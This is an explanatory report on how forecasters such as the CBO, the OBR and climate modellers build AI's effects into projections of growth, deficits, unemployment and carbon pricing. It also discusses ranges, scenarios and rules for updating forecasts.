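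The median suits someone who wants to know what kind of decade to expect, and the mean suits someone whose gains and losses are proportional to changes in GDP, such as a fund that owns shares across the whole economy. Many AI projections give neither, because they use a single value for each input without stating how likely the true value is to be higher.

Governments use a budget baseline to measure the cost of new policies, so it has to rest on a consistent method that does not favour one party's plans. Stress tests estimate what would happen in a bad but plausible case. Regulators, for example, use them to check whether banks could survive a deep recession. The people who run these tests deliberately choose an unlikely scenario, so the results are little guide to what they expect.

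### How budget offices treat AI

The US and British budget offices both use central forecasts, so neither sets out to be conservative. CBO (2026) puts its projections "in the middle of the range of likely outcomes" under current law. It expects US growth of 1.8 percent a year in 2027 and 2028. AI raises productivity in that forecast, but lower immigration slows labour force growth, and the boost from the 2025 tax and spending law fades. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives the same 1.8 percent average for 2027 to 2036.

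CSIS describes the February 2026 outlook as the first in which the CBO adjusted its baseline for AI. The adjustment is 0.1 percentage points a year. AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* contrasts the resulting growth rate with the 3.0 percent the administration expects. After ten years, the economy would be 12 percent larger at the administration's growth rate than at the CBO's.

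An estimate of 0.1 points is low for an office that aims for the middle, since most published estimates for the US are higher. One defence is that the baseline rests on past growth, which already reflects a steady supply of new technologies. If AI partly replaces gains that other inventions would have made, it adds less to the trend than it contributes to growth.

CSIS reports the CBO's published rule of thumb that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth reduces deficits by about $300 billion over ten years. If AI added 0.4 points instead of the baseline's 0.1, deficits would be about $900 billion lower. Arnon calculated that an average gain of 0.15 points would reduce deficits by $400 billion, which is close to the $450 billion the rule implies.

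CSIS warns that misreading the productivity data could add $2.2 trillion to federal borrowing. That would require overestimating productivity growth by about 0.7 percentage points a year, as could happen if forecasters treated the whole recent pickup as permanent. If the CBO's adjustment for AI proved wrong, it would add only about a seventh of that sum.

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces Britain's official forecasts, kept its earlier judgement in its October *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) that TFP growth will reach 0.8 percent a year in 2030. Resultsense (2025), a business website, reports that the OBR's November 2025 forecast already included 0.2 percentage points from AI by 2030. The October outlook lists wider adoption of AI among the reasons growth could turn out higher.

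The OBR does not look especially cautious next to other British forecasters. *Narrow street*, from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, forecast TFP growth of only 0.4 percent by 2030. The gap between the two forecasts is twice the contribution the OBR attributed to AI.

The OBR's five-year horizon matters as much as its inputs. AllMind AI's *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* reports an OBR estimate that AI could add up to 0.8 points to productivity growth over the next decade, probably in the second half, after the forecast ends. A government that plans around a five-year forecast therefore leaves out most of that gain, even if no one chose a low input.

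If productivity growth were 0.5 percentage points above the OBR's forecast, annual borrowing would fall by as much as £50 billion. If it were 0.5 points below, borrowing would rise by as much as £40 billion. The government expects to meet its main budget target, for 2029–30, with only £15 billion to spare. This explains why a finance ministry wants to avoid relying on AI gains that may not arrive.

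Fast growth might also help the budget less than these rules imply. The OBR notes that labour income has a higher effective tax rate than any other kind of income. If AI raised profits while wages fell, as in some scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, tax revenue would rise less than it does in ordinary growth, and a treasury could overestimate its revenue even with a correct GDP forecast.

### Planning for job losses

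A low growth forecast can encourage officials to assume that few people will lose their jobs. The CBO expects the unemployment rate to peak at 4.6 percent in 2026 and fall to 4.4 percent in 2028, while AI raises productivity. The OBR expects British unemployment to fall from 5.1 percent in 2027 to 4.3 percent in 2030. Both are reasonable central forecasts, but officials can't use them to decide how much unemployment the benefit system should be able to handle.

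Gary Hamel's *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (2026) makes the reassuring case, citing Goldman Sachs economists who expect AI to raise US unemployment by half a percentage point, with the effect fading within two years. It adds that job losses caused by technology have fallen as a share of employment over the past 30 years, despite automation in manufacturing, finance and retailing. That record is good evidence about machines that took over particular tasks in particular industries, but weaker evidence about a technology that many kinds of office worker could face at once.

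Carson Group's *Will AI Lead to a Productivity Boom AND an Economic and Market Crash?* summarises a much darker thought experiment by Citrini Research, set in June 2028. In this scenario, unemployment is 10.2 percent, the economy has been in recession since early 2027, and output per hour is growing at its fastest rate since the 1950s. Citrini Research did not offer it as a forecast, but it is a useful stress test because it combines capable AI with weak demand, a combination that planners would miss if they simply lowered their growth forecasts.

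Low growth does not guarantee that few workers will be displaced, because AI that is barely cheaper than people can still replace them. Someone planning for job losses should worry most about fast adoption with small savings, and small savings also lower projected growth.

Whether to prepare for rapid AI progress depends on probabilities and costs rather than on the most likely outcome. Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance by 2030. A retraining scheme that would help only in that case is worth setting up in advance if it would then prevent losses of more than about seven times its cost, since 1/0.14 is about 7.1. A treasury could use the same 14 percent to justify not spending in advance the extra tax revenue that rapid progress would bring.

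### A growth assumption inside a climate model

Growth projections also affect research in other fields. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to DICE, a model of the world economy and climate that economists use to estimate the damage from carbon emissions. In the model, growth in output per person slows to 1.8 percent a year by 2100 without AI. It stays at about 2.1 percent if AI resembles earlier information technology, and rises to 4.1 percent in 2100 if AI resembles an industrial revolution.

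| With little climate policy | No AI | AI like earlier information technology | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per person in 2100 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Emissions in 2100, billion tonnes of CO₂ | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Extra warming by 2100 | – | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |
| Damage per tonne of CO₂ emitted in 2050 | $166 | $126 | $425 |

The assumed growth rate determines whether AI raises or lowers the optimal carbon tax. In the cautious scenario, AI lowers the optimal tax in 2100 from $356 a tonne to $291, because it helps people adapt to a hotter climate and so reduces the damage from each extra tonne of carbon. In the fast-growth scenario, the extra emissions outweigh the help with adaptation, and the tax rises to $557. A climate ministry that treated the low growth estimate as the careful choice would end up with the weaker climate policy.

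That reversal depends on the assumption that AI helps people adapt. Without it, the cautious version gives damage of $171 a tonne in 2050, slightly more than in a world without AI.

Ye and colleagues also ran 2,000 simulations to show the uncertainty in their results. They varied three inputs related to adaptation and emissions but held each version's growth path fixed. The trade-off between investing in AI and cutting emissions depends mostly on AI's economic prospects, so the uncertainty bands leave out much of the uncertainty. Even their upper case is moderate by the standards of the AI debate, since it is close to the baseline of Moll and Imas, who doubt that double-digit growth is coming soon.

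### Ranges, scenarios and rules for updating

Many forecasters publish a range rather than a single number, but a range helps only if readers know how likely the outcome is to fall inside it. Aghion and Bunel's range runs from the product of the lowest plausible inputs to the product of the highest. If "lowest plausible" meant the 5th percentile of each of four independent inputs, the chance of a result below the range would be about 1 in 2,000. The range would then be far too wide to represent what they expect.

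Simulation avoids this problem. A computer draws each input at random from its distribution, multiplies the inputs, and repeats this thousands of times. The forecaster has to state a distribution for every input and how the inputs move together. Those choices are also guesses, but readers can see and dispute them.

The OBR bases its probabilities on its past forecast errors. On that basis it gives a one-in-five chance that British growth in 2027 will exceed 2.25 percent, and a similar chance that the economy will shrink. This method works well for ordinary shocks, but it can't capture the risk of an event unlike anything in the record, and the OBR says that future risks will probably differ from past ones.

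Scenarios handle unfamiliar events better, because the author can describe a world that has never existed. But readers tend to pick the scenario they like, as when Jack Clark of Anthropic quoted the GDP figure from the company's extreme scenario. Attaching probabilities to scenarios, as the Forecasting Research Institute's survey did, makes it harder to pick one selectively and lets readers calculate an average.

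The remedy forecasters use least is to announce in advance what evidence would change their numbers. In its October outlook, the OBR reports that 30 percent of British businesses used AI in September 2026, up from 15 percent two years earlier. Output per worker has recently grown by 7.6 percent a year in information and communication and by 3.7 percent in professional services. Its growth has also picked up in hotels and restaurants, which AI has probably affected much less. The OBR left its TFP judgement unchanged and promised to keep watching. That was a reasonable reading of mixed evidence, but outsiders cannot tell what evidence would have led the OBR to change its judgement.

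A rule based on GDP growth alone would react too slowly. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI adds 0.5 points to yearly growth and an 80 percent chance that it adds 0.1. The next year, growth is a point higher than she would have expected without AI. Since growth often varies by a point from year to year, she should raise her probability of the larger effect only to 25 percent.

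Rules based on the inputs would react sooner. A forecaster could commit to replacing the cost saving each year with the average from the newest trials, or to raising the projected adoption path if survey results stayed above it for a year. AI Frontiers similarly recommends that governments treat projections as hypotheses and check them against data that statistical agencies already collect. CSIS also calls for better data and points to the AI DATA Act, a bipartisan Senate bill that would expand federal data collection on AI.

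These rules work only if the statistics behind them keep the same meaning from year to year. A forecaster who mechanically followed an adoption rule would have raised the growth projection in late 2025 merely because the US Census Bureau had reworded its AI question.
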